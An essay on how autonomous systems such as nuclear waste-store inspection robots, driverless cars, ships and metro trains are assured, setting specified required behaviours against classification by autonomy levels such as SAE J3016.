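# Assuring autonomous systems: required behaviours, autonomy levels and the practice of safety-critical engineering

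## What assurance of an autonomous system means

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions within set limits without a human directing each one. Driverless cars are a familiar example. Others fly through mines, follow cables along the seabed, or drive around parts of nuclear sites where a person would be exposed to radiation. Someone, usually a regulator or the company that runs the site, has to approve each system before it is used. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that the system will behave acceptably in use.

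The term "autonomous system" has no sharp boundary. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision, but adds that a robot may plan its own path towards a goal set by a remote operator, so autonomy comes in degrees. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their ability to respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. People want autonomous systems for that ability, but it also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers and practitioners, still calls the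 assurance of such systems an unresolved issue.

Assurance is based on evidence and is not a guarantee. The evidence comes partly from how engineers developed the system and partly from how the finished system performs. Dstl wants teams to spend some of their effort trying to make the system misbehave, because a team that has found no evidence against its own system probably hasn't looked hard enough. Verification checks the system against its specification, while validation checks it against the user's needs, so a robot built exactly to a bad specification passes verification but fails validation. The amount of evidence needed depends on risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure combined with its consequences, and on how long and how widely people use the system. A fleet of transatlantic airliners needs far more evidence than a few machines that run for a short time.

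### A robot in a waste store

A small wheeled robot could inspect a store of radioactive waste. It would leave a charging station outside the room, drive a fixed route between the containers, pause at set points to take photographs and radiation readings, send them to a monitoring station and return. Researchers have built most of the parts of such a system. *Autonomous Robot Navigation with Rich Information Mapping in Nuclear Storage Environments* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes a vehicle that counted containers, recorded their ID tags and took gamma measurements among mock-ups of uranium hexafluoride containers. The aim was to reduce the time human inspectors spend near the real ones. Later work at the University of Manchester uses a commercial four-wheeled robot, the Scout Mini, for the same sort of patrol.

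A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot rolling towards a container with too little room to stop. A behaviour requirement is a testable statement of what the system must or must not do under stated conditions, with a stated performance or failure rate. For example, in *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) require the Scout Mini robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They tested this requirement in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory.

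This requirement is plain, but it still has gaps. The duty to stop begins when the robot *detects* the obstacle, so a robot that drives into a container its sensor missed has not broken the rule. The requirement also sets no numerical limit on how often the robot may fail to stop. British nuclear practice requires more. According to *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), a safety case starts by identifying hazards, and their analysis can require a probabilistic claim that the guard or control system must meet.

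Whether the sensor misses the container depends in turn on the room. The operating context is the set of places, conditions and other actors for which engineers have specified the system. For road vehicles, it is called the operational design domain. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of an office robot whose context lists "walls" and "doors". Some sensors, including the laser ranging that many robots use, can't detect a translucent door, so the context has to record what the doors are made of. But too much detail soon makes the number of combinations to analyse unmanageable.

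For the waste store, the operating context includes assumptions about the mission. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a nuclear case with two such assumptions: the robot has a detailed map of its inspection points, and the radiation in the room stays stable once the robot is inside. If the radiation rises during a patrol, the robot is outside its operating context even if it has not moved.

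All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to show that the system is sufficiently safe both inside its operating context and when it leaves that context. For operation inside the context, the developer lists the hazardous scenarios, defines a way of operating that deals with each of them, and shows with evidence that the design follows it. The developer must also justify the list itself, because the safety case is worth little if a hazard is missing from it.

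### Reliable and safe are different things

Fisher and colleagues call a system reliable to the extent that it consistently meets its requirements. Reliability is therefore always relative to some requirement, which distinguishes it from safety.

Suppose a software fault locks the robot's wheels whenever anyone switches it on. The robot would be safe, because it would never hit a container or break the 5-centimetre rule, but it would be useless, because it could never meet the requirement to inspect the store. Dstl makes a similar point about adding a simple monitor that puts an autonomous system into a stationary safe state when something goes wrong. The monitor reduces the confidence one needs in the clever component, but a system that spends most of its time standing still isn't much use.

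A system can also be reliable but unsafe. For example, a robot might finish its patrol every night for a year but scrape the same container each time because nobody wrote a clearance requirement.

Stopping isn't always safe, either. Dstl gives the examples of a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway and one stopped on a level crossing. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot patrolling a waste store that halts where it is when the radiation passes an upper threshold, then waits for recovery. If a person has to walk in to fetch it, the halt protects the containers but sends that person to the spot with the high reading. Whether that is the right trade-off depends on the site, but someone has to make it deliberately. The same applies to the stopping distance, since a longer one should mean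 fewer collisions but may also mean more abandoned patrols.

### Two descriptions of the same robot

There are two ways to describe this robot to the person who must approve it. The shorter is to give its autonomy level, which ranks it by how much of a task it does and how much it leaves to a human. The robot's level might be "operates alone, human can intervene".

With that phrase, a site manager can start to work out whether anyone needs to be on duty during a patrol, whether that person needs a control for taking over and training in when to use it, and who is responsible if they don't use it. Regulators care about these questions too. Abeywickrama and colleagues report on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, where the challenges included working out the level of automation of each function and the training that goes with it. The evidence participants wanted to see included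 guarantees that operators can intervene when needed.

The other description is a list of required behaviours. For example, the robot keeps its distance from containers and returns when communication is lost. Researchers have worked on the return behaviour for a mine-inspection drone, one of the case studies in Farrell and colleagues. The drone retraces its path and lands after a failure such as signal loss. Once someone has defined "distance" and "lost" numerically, an engineer knows what to build and a tester knows what to test. After an accident, an investigator can say whether the robot behaved as required. But neither behaviour specifies who should be watching the robot or who is to blame for an accident.

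The autonomy level does not show how much a system can do, so a high level alone is not evidence of a capable machine. "Operates alone" fits both a robot that only drives a fixed route and one that also decides which containers deserve a closer look. Fisher and colleagues call this range of tasks the *scope* of autonomy, and point out that scope and level can trade off against each other. Designers often narrow what a system does so that it can do the rest with less help.

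Loss of communication best shows the difference between a robot's autonomy level and its behaviour. When the radio link drops, the level stays the same, but the human who "can intervene" no longer can, and the outcome depends on what the robot does next. The patrol robot described by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues is a less obvious case. It has an ordinary patrol mode, a caution mode in which it slows down because radiation has passed a lower threshold, and an emergency mode in which it halts. In the caution and emergency modes it ignores the operator's inputs by design, so that nobody can make it do something unsafe. "Human can intervene" is therefore true only in patrol mode. Giving each mode its own level could repair the description, but that requires knowing the modes and what triggers them, which is already most of a behaviour description.

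### When the behaviour comes from data

An inspector can find the 5-centimetre rule in the robot's program and read it. But suppose the robot must also spot corrosion on the containers it photographs. Nobody can write down pixel by pixel what corrosion looks like, so the engineers collect photographs, label the ones that show it, and let a learning algorithm adjust a model until its answers mostly match the labels. The written requirement is still something like "identify corroded containers", but there is no design step between that requirement and the numbers inside the model that records how the robot should handle a stain, a shadow or a container lying on its side.

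Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why this matters for assurance. Conventional assurance assumes a complete specification of the right behaviour for every input. If engineers had one for the corrosion job, they could probably write the function as ordinary software instead of training a model. Without one, the training data becomes the specification in practice, and it may differ from what the designer intended. Reviewers of ordinary software trace each requirement through the design and into the code, removing the faults they find, but with a trained model they can trace it only as far as the data.

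Repairs are difficult for the same reason. An engineer who finds that the model mistakes stains for corrosion has to change the data or the training and produce a new model, which may behave differently on every other photograph, including those the old model got right. Test results are also hard to generalise from, because a model's output can change sharply between two inputs that look almost alike. Correct answers on both are therefore weak evidence about the inputs in between. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that testing alone could give the necessary confidence. These problems arise even when engineers freeze the model before deployment. If the robot kept learning inside the store, its developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard expects to be infeasible in most cases.

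Machine learning is only part of the difficulty. Farrell and colleagues list open assurance problems for all 11 of the case studies they compare, although machine learning is "not central" in eight of them. Learning adds to the difficulty by taking away the document that an assessor would normally start from.

A partial solution is to describe what should not occur, which Dstl suggests can be easier when nobody can describe everything that a component may do. It also suggests that behaviours of the form "the system should always" or "the system should never" are especially valuable for assurance. For example, an engineer can require that the corrosion detector never steers the robot, even without being able to define corrosion.

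### Four positions

People who work on these systems disagree about what an approver should ask for. Their positions come down to four:

- Classify by level: rank the system by how much of the task the machine does, and let the rank guide the rules and the scrutiny that apply to it.
- Abandon levels: stop ranking whole systems, because one rank conceals which functions the machine performs, when it performs them and what the human is doing meanwhile.
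- Specify behaviours: write down what the system must and must not do in its operating context, and collect evidence that it complies.
- Limit what cannot be specified: where nobody can write the behaviour down completely, restrict what the component can affect, and let something simpler watch over it.

Classifying systems by level and abandoning levels are the only two positions that contradict each other, and most people who hold one position borrow from another. The behaviour approach has strong support at the University of York, where the first objective in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Defining required behaviour* is to define how a robot or autonomous system must behave to be sufficiently safe. Yet Hawkins and colleagues, also at York, use the car industry's levels to explain how one vehicle's autonomous capabilities differ from another's.

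Because confidence in a learned component is so hard to establish, Adelard's report bases the justification mainly on the wider system around that component, including monitors and human supervisors. The report also proposes a short scale of autonomy levels and recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) lists the level of autonomy alongside the consequence of failure as matters for risk modelling, which makes the level one input among several rather than a description of the machine.

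Benjumea and colleagues' robot has both a specified behaviour and a limit. Its navigation software uses probabilistic methods that can occasionally produce an unsafe motion, and nobody has proved it correct. A small separate program enforces the 5-centimetre rule, and the team checked that program's decisions across all its possible executions. Their proof covers the decision to stop but not the low-level processing of the sensor data on which that decision depends.

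The disagreement is narrower than the four slogans make it seem. It is about what an approver should ask for first, and whether an autonomy level adds anything once the required behaviours, including the human's, are written down.

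## The case for classifying systems by autonomy level

Defenders of autonomy levels think a level is the quickest way to find out what the human will still be doing. The idea developed in work on undersea vehicles, before most of the machines now classified this way existed.

### From ten levels to four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine that someone controls from a distance. An undersea teleoperator without a cable is awkward to control because signals have to travel by sound, at about 1,500 metres a second. An operator who moves a robot arm 3 km away waits about four seconds to see the result. It's easier to give the machine a whole task, such as closing a valve, but then someone has to settle which decisions the machine may make by itself.

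At level 1 on their scale, the human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not take. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

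The difference between level 5 and level 6 matters most if the operator falls asleep or the link fails. At level 5 the valve stays as it is because nobody has approved the action, while at level 6 the machine turns it without approval. "Human can intervene" describes both cases, so a well-drawn scale can be more informative than such loose phrases.

This scale mostly covers decisions, but machines do other things too. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The waste-store robot might take its photographs unaided and flag those that seem to show corrosion, but leave an engineer to decide on repairs and a maintenance crew to carry them out. Its level would be high for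 acquiring information, medium for analysis, and low for deciding and acting.

Parasuraman and his co-authors meant this as a tool for designers. For each stage, a designer picks a level and considers how it would affect the human's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, then how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. Where mistakes are dangerous, Parasuraman and his colleagues were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily than to automate the decision. Whether levels predict how people perform is a question for experiments, which a later section covers.

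### The six levels for road vehicles

The best-known scale today comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, published the first edition in 2014 and the current one in April 2021. In September 2026, BSI, the British standards body, still listed the equivalent international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. Work on its ISO/SAE successor began in August 2023.

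J3016 starts by defining the driving task. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of it. A manufacturer finds the level by asking a series of questions about who does what:

- Does the system either steer or control the speed, and keep doing so as conditions change? If so, it is at least level 1.
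- Does it do both at once? That makes it at least level 2.
- Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that the driving task requires? Then it is at least level 3.
- Does it also perform the fallback, meaning the response when something fails or when the car leaves its operating context? Then it is at least level 4.
- Can it do all this wherever and whenever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive? Only then is it level 5.

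The fallback can be to continue the drive or to bring the car to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, a level 4 car that develops a fault in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and call for help.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
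| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Shared: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks or a fault is evident | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Neither automatic emergency braking nor ordinary cruise control raises a car above level 0. Emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged, and cruise control holds a speed without reacting to the traffic ahead.

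Levels apply to individual features, not to whole cars. One car might have level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 valet parking. SAE International, which publishes the most widely used scale, says that an accurate description of any feature between levels 1 and 4 needs both its level and its operating context. Many complaints about levels are really about people leaving out the operating context.

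### Who has to watch the road

A level 2 car and a level 3 car can look identical from outside, as both steer and keep their distance from the car in front. They differ in what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

At level 2 the driver supervises, because the system can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to watch both the road and the system, and step in without waiting for a warning. At level 3 the person may stop watching. They become the human fallback and need only be "receptive", meaning that they would notice a request to take over or an obvious fault. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without having monitored it. The human fallback should notice and respond if a tyre bursts and the car pulls to one side, even without a request from the system, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops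 out of a side mirror. After the system issues a request, it keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready.

A system's autonomy level determines whether the driver or the system must watch for hazards. In October 2025 a car in an assisted-driving mode ran into a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the official investigation named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the primary causes. That finding only makes sense if the driver was still responsible for watching the road. If the car had been using a level 3 feature within its operating context, the system would have had to detect the lorry.

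Responsibility for the fallback also moves from the person to the system between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 feature may be able to pull over by itself in most situations, but it stays at level 3 if it sometimes depends on a person. At level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and can sleep.

### Words, blame and supervision

The simplest argument for autonomy levels is that they give people terms with a shared meaning. SAE International found that people use "self-driving" for cars with no driver present, cars in which nobody is performing the driving task, and cars whose system does any part of that task. A law about "self-driving cars" might therefore cover a few experimental taxis or most new cars. A law about level 3 and level 4 features has a much clearer scope. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that China's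 mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027, sets its scope this way.

Fixed definitions also make it easier to spot misleading claims. Chinese carmakers have advertised "L2.9 smart driving", which sounds as if the car needs almost no supervision. J3016 doesn't allow fractional levels, so if the driver still has to watch the road, the feature is level 2.

This argument depends on everyone using the same scale, as they do in road transport but not at sea. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) lists four rival schemes for ships, so "level 4" means little unless the scheme is named. The International Maritime Organization has four degrees of autonomy, and the industry has six levels of control, which Britain's Defence Maritime Regulator has adopted. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, has seven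 levels, while its Norwegian counterpart DNV uses modes that run from remote control to full autonomy.

The argument from responsibility is stronger. SAE took most of its levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had published them in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation, so responsibility was a concern from the beginning. J3016 assigns roles according to how the manufacturer designed the system and what it told the user, regardless of how the system or the user behaves in practice. A level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the human fallback. Defenders of levels can fairly call this a strength, because everyone knows their duties before an accident and nobody can change them afterwards.

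SAE describes its levels as technical, not legal, so lawmakers still have to attach liability to them. China has begun to do this. City News Service reports that carmakers there often escaped blame by calling a feature a mere assistant, but will now bear some legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4. Even when a duty is clear, a person may be unable to perform it. Under J3016, the sleeping user would have the same role even if it was predictable that they would fall asleep.

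Levels can also show where supervision is needed. They can help a regulator decide, for example, which cars should have a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. SAE International says such monitoring is mainly useful at levels 2 and 3. Evidence from the road hasn't shown much misuse of level 1 features, and from level 4 upwards the car can reach a safe stop without anyone's help. The need for supervision is therefore greatest in the middle of the scale, where the machine does enough for people to relax but still depends on them.

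Greater autonomy does require stronger evidence that the machine is safe. Barker and colleagues point out that human intervention is one of the controls on risk, so a ship without it needs a safer system to compensate. They borrow two categories from IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on using AI in safety functions. They apply the first, in which the AI cannot make the decision automatically, where a human authorises what the AI proposes. The second covers AI that can make the decision automatically, and its safety target is correspondingly higher. The short scale that Adelard proposed for nuclear sites and the newer scales for AI agents are also meant to match the level of scrutiny to the system's independence.

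### Moving up one level at a time

If each autonomy level removes some human control, a cautious operator can start at a low level and move up. Barker and colleagues make this case for ships in the most detail, and call their strategy "crawl, walk, run". They are consultants at Safeguard Engineering, and one of them, Groom, was previously Britain's Defence Maritime Regulator.

A vessel begins at a low level of control in a well-defined area, with strong outside protections and pessimistic assumptions about its AI. The operator gathers evidence while the vessel works there. As confidence grows, the operator relaxes the restrictions and raises the level of control, and the assurance becomes more rigorous. At each stage the operator has to show that the vessel is acceptably safe for the risk it poses then, so nobody has to prove the fully autonomous ship safe before the first voyage.

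Their worked example is a collision-avoidance system. Cameras feed a neural network that identifies other vessels and objects, radar provides a second source of information, and the network doesn't learn while at sea. They add requirements for the network's data because conventional safety standards can't fully cover such a network. For instance, the developer has to specify which kinds of object, weather and background the data covers, have independent people label the images, and check that the labels agree. Like Adelard, they are wary of a network that keeps learning in use, and they advise against using one by itself for a safety function. They also suggest that a ship could drop to a lower level of control when its system behaves unexpectedly.

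The whole proposal is built from existing standards, and the paper reports no trials. The approach is plausible for functions that a machine already performs at the lower level. For example, if an operator has to approve every change of course over a thousand voyages, the records will show how often the operator rejected the system's proposals, which is good evidence about how it would steer without approval.

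The records are much less useful for functions that the human performed. If the operator dealt with every breakdown on those thousand voyages, there is no record of the ship handling one itself. SAE International distinguishes driving from fallback and notes that a system capable of one isn't necessarily capable of the other. Before moving to a higher autonomy level, the operator would have to test the fallback deliberately, perhaps by cutting the radio link in a trial area with a crew on board to take over. Staged introduction works only if, at each step, someone identifies which human tasks the machine will take over and tests it on them.

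J3016 gives this argument less support than one might expect. SAE International says its levels are nominal, meaning the numbers are labels and do not imply an order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment. A carmaker can go straight to level 4. A prototype feature designed for level 4 is still level 4 when a test driver supervises it, because the level reflects the intended design. The carmaker can gather evidence by starting with a test driver on a few streets, then removing the driver and adding streets, without changing level. So staged introduction doesn't need a scale of levels. A scale helps mainly by fixing in advance where the operator has to stop and produce evidence.

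### Why the grades work on metros

Railways have the most convincing example of a working scale. The international standard IEC 62290-1 defines five Grades of Automation for trains. At grade 0 the driver runs the train on sight. At grade 1 a driver still starts and stops the train, but a protection system guards against missed signals. At grade 2 the train runs itself between stations, while a driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and handles emergencies. London's Victoria line works this way. Grade 3 trains, such as those on London's Docklands Light Railway, have no driver in the cab, but an attendant on board operates the doors and can drive in an emergency. Grade 4 trains, such as those on the Dubai Metro and Vancouver's SkyTrain, need no staff on board.

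The grades are informative because every metro train has the same few jobs: to start, stop, open and close its doors, avoid obstacles and cope with emergencies. Each grade specifies which of these jobs a person does, so a city that orders a grade 4 line knows that it will need some other way to keep people off the track, usually platform screen doors. The grade is shorthand for a list of functions that everyone in the industry already knows. Most of the safety comes from a separate protection system rather than from the grade. This system keeps the trains apart, and the software that drives them from station to station can't override it.

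The technical difficulty of automation also depends on where a vehicle operates. SAE International notes that airport shuttles and similar people movers have run at level 4 for decades, because they follow a fixed course behind barriers and little can get in their way. A level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem despite its lower level.

A driverless train can hit an obstacle if something gets onto its closed track. In Taiwan in 2023, a construction crane fell onto the Taichung metro line ahead of a stationary driverless train. An attendant warned the control centre, but applying the brakes remotely would have taken about 20 seconds, and the train set off and hit the crane. A driver watching the track would at least have had the chance to keep the train stopped.

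Railways with more open tracks have already had to add to the scale. The Japanese operator JR Kyushu runs automated trains on a line with level crossings, where cars and pedestrians can get onto the track. An attendant in the cab watches for obstacles and makes emergency stops, an arrangement that Japanese railways call grade 2.5. Driverless running on main lines is still mostly limited to research and pilot projects. In 2025 German standards bodies published a specification for describing a train's operating context, which metros had not needed because their context barely varied.

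The grades seem to work because the track is closed and the functions are fixed. This limits the argument, but some autonomous systems meet the same conditions. The waste-store robot drives a fixed route in a closed room and has only a few jobs, which makes it more like a metro train than a car. A site with many such robots could probably agree on a handful of useful grades, as long as the radiation stays stable and the aisles stay clear.

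## The case against autonomy levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the US Department of Defense to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy". The Board advises the Secretary of Defense, and its task force thought the armed services were using too little autonomy, partly because of confusion about the word. It had seen the services, and even groups within a single service, spend time and money on competing definitions.

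### Objections from the Pentagon's advisers

The Board complained that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Military planners had turned levels into roadmaps, in which each milestone was a function for the computer to perform. In the Board's view, engineers working towards these milestones neglected the displays and tools that would let an operator check what the machine was doing, and the services used extra staff to make up for the missing tools. Small drones, for example, often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. The Board thought existing software could plan the search and point out objects of interest, which would let one part-time operator handle several drones.

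This complaint is weaker against J3016, which defines the driver's duties as well as the system's. But a level 3 label doesn't show that the takeover warning is loud enough, or that the driver will understand the traffic in time.

The Board also objected that levels imply discrete grades of machine intelligence. It saw autonomy as a continuum, and blamed the confusion on popular versions of Sheridan's work. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a human and a machine are interacting at a given moment, but planners read it as a scale on which each level is harder to build than the last. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan told critics that the 1978 paper was never intended as guidance for system design. The Board's objection is therefore mostly to a misreading. It doesn't apply to J3016, whose levels are defined by how tasks are divided between the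 human and the machine, not by the machine's intelligence.

A harder objection to dismiss is that levels suggest a single level for a whole mission. Several functions run at once, and each can divide the work between human and machine differently. A drone may steer itself while a human studies its pictures, then hand the steering back for landing. It is at several levels at once, so giving it one number means ignoring some of its functions. J3016 avoids part of this problem by rating features instead of cars, but the objection still holds against any label for a whole vehicle.

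### Allocating functions instead

The Board wanted to replace levels with an explicit allocation of work. Designers would list the cognitive functions a mission needs, such as planning a route or detecting a fault, and decide whether a human, a computer or both should perform each one. They would decide this separately for each phase of the mission and each echelon, meaning a rank of user with its own span of control. In their briefing *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, the task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), assign navigation and fault detection to a drone's pilot, replanning to the section leader, and decisions about the wider scenario to the mission commander.

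A similar allocation for the waste-store robot might look like this:

| Function, and the person responsible for it | Before the patrol | During the patrol | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles (operator) | Not needed | Robot | Robot |
| Choosing the route (team leader) | Team leader | Robot proposes a detour, team leader approves it | Robot retraces its path |
| Deciding whether to continue (site manager) | Site manager | Site manager | Robot, which returns to its charger |

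No single autonomy level describes this robot. When the link fails, the robot takes over two decisions from people. A reviewer can see which decisions these are and ask whether the robot is fit to make them.

The Board also wanted designers to state what they give up with each choice. It listed five trade-offs:

- the best performance in expected conditions against the ability to cope with surprises
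- following a plan efficiently against checking thoroughly that it still fits
- centralised against distributed control
- a local against a global view of the situation
- short-term against long-term goals

Its examples came largely from the Predator, a large US military drone. The extra data that Predators collected required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The Board estimated that having the aircraft handle takeoff and landing, instead of a human, could reduce 30% of the Predator's operating costs.

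These examples show that work was badly allocated, but not that a scale of levels caused the problem. The Board offered its framework as a starting point for the department to refine, not as a tested method. The framework also shares a weakness with levels, because the table above records who avoids obstacles but not how often they fail to. Its trade-offs at least prompt designers to consider performance, but designers can't settle them without measurements, and the Board called for a formal measure of brittleness.

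The Defense Science Board's next study of the subject, the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), took a similar direction. It sometimes uses the term "autonomous capabilities" instead of "autonomous systems", on the grounds that no machine or person is truly autonomous. It groups the underlying technologies by whether they help a machine sense, decide, act or work in a team.

### Two industries that tried levels

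Some airlines wrote automation levels into their rules for pilots and later took them out. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning use this as evidence that levels fail in practice. They draw on a 2013 report that Abbott, McKenney and Railsback wrote for the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which brought together US regulators and the aviation industry.

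The airlines had defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. But an airliner has several automatic features that pilots can select independently. The autopilot moves the flight controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, the flight director shows the pilot where to steer but does not steer, and the flight management system calculates guidance along a programmed route. After training and flying with the rigid definitions for some time, several airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

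The difficulty is partly logical. Suppose a plane has only an autopilot and an autothrottle. With both off it is clearly at the bottom of the scale, and with both on it is clearly at the top. If only one is on, either the machine steers while the pilot sets the power or the other way round, and neither arrangement is more automated than the other in any obvious sense. Four features that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, and only "all on" and "all off" can be ranked against every other combination. (Real aircraft don't allow every combination, but they also have more settings than on and off.)

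Abbott reports in *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* that airlines also ended up keeping rigid definitions only for the highest level, with everything on, and the lowest, with everything off. J3016 has the same problem at level 1, which doesn't specify whether the driver is still steering or still controlling the speed.

Pilots need to know exactly which automatic features are switched on. The working group found mode selection errors, in which a pilot picks the wrong setting of an automatic feature, in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. Some airlines told pilots to turn off all automatic features when confused, but the group warned that this could be too simple, because in some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the engine control on.

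The finding about levels is based on interviews, and the group does not give an exact number of airlines or claim that flying became safer after the airlines changed their policies. The airlines were using levels to instruct pilots, not to approve aircraft, so the case is only indirectly relevant to assurance. Abbott herself still considers levels useful for communicating ideas.

Jamieson and Skraaning's other case comes from oil and gas drilling. At an engineering workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing levels, including Sheridan and Verplank's, over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was there, checked that he had understood, Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction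 and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

This evidence is thin. It consists of a critic of autonomy levels recalling one group's silence, with no example of a design that levels made worse. But these specialists had spent several meetings on the idea before deciding they couldn't use it.

Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where he works, doesn't use automation categories when it approves the design of a crewed aircraft. Its specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions, along with how each is implemented and what the design assumes about the pilot, and categories would hide the details they need.

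Kaliardos illustrates the loss with J3016. He starts with three driving functions: controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal and a fallback mode, which makes six. For each of these, someone or something may also have to judge whether conditions are suitable, which makes 12, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. If either a human or a machine could perform each of the 24, there would be more than 16 million possible allocations, but J3016 has only six levels.

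Most of those allocations would make no sense, and every classification has to discard some information to be useful. A small set of levels is a problem only if the person using it needs the discarded information, and someone approving an aircraft evidently does.

### Imperfect, but the best guide available?

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, an engineering professor who defended levels in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. By their account, Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given conflicting results, but he would keep levels because they are "handy" and because they are the best thing researchers can offer designers until someone finds a replacement.

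As a remedy, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, calls for descriptions of how people respond to various levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed design frameworks. He had already tried this on SAE's levels for cars.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help if the concept itself is faulty, and question how useful a model can be when it predicts poorly. They also reject the demand for a replacement, because people who insist on keeping a bad tool until a better one arrives have less reason to look for one. In their work on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether a crew should interact with many automated agents or with one that represents the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should handle that interaction. They found no useful guidance on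 either question in research on levels.

Kaber's defence of levels, that nothing better is available, has some merit for a designer, who has to start somewhere. Even Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels offer an intuitive description, and suggest that the problems may start after the conceptual design phase. But the defence doesn't work for an approver, because the FAA already has a better method, which is to examine aircraft function by function.

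Another way to defend autonomy levels is to assign a separate level to each function. Parasuraman and his colleagues did this with their four stages. Two years earlier, the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had similarly recommended high levels of automation for decisions that involve little uncertainty or risk. For decisions with more of either, it recommended that the machine do no more than suggest a preferred option, unless the design could prevent controllers from losing vigilance, awareness and skill.

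Giving each function its own level answers the objection that a system can be at several levels at once. The levels could even vary by phase, like the entries in the robot's table. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that researchers who take this approach will end up describing one unique situation after another, with no general predictions to offer designers. That is acceptable to an approver, because approval concerns one particular system. But the approver no longer has one number that sums up the machine, which was much of the appeal of levels. And in the air traffic proposal, someone has to analyse the risk of each function before choosing its level, so the level can't replace that analysis.

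### Who acts, and how well

A more basic objection applies even when every function has its own level. A level names who acts, not how well they act.

Two versions of the waste-store robot could have the same autonomy level, "operate alone, human can intervene", even if one were a hundred times more likely to hit a container. Suppose both drive the same route, make 250 patrols a year and have to stop for obstacles 40 times per patrol, or 10,000 times a year. One fails to stop once in 100,000 times, so it hits something about once in ten years. The other has a poorer sensor and fails once in 1,000 times, so it has about ten collisions a year.

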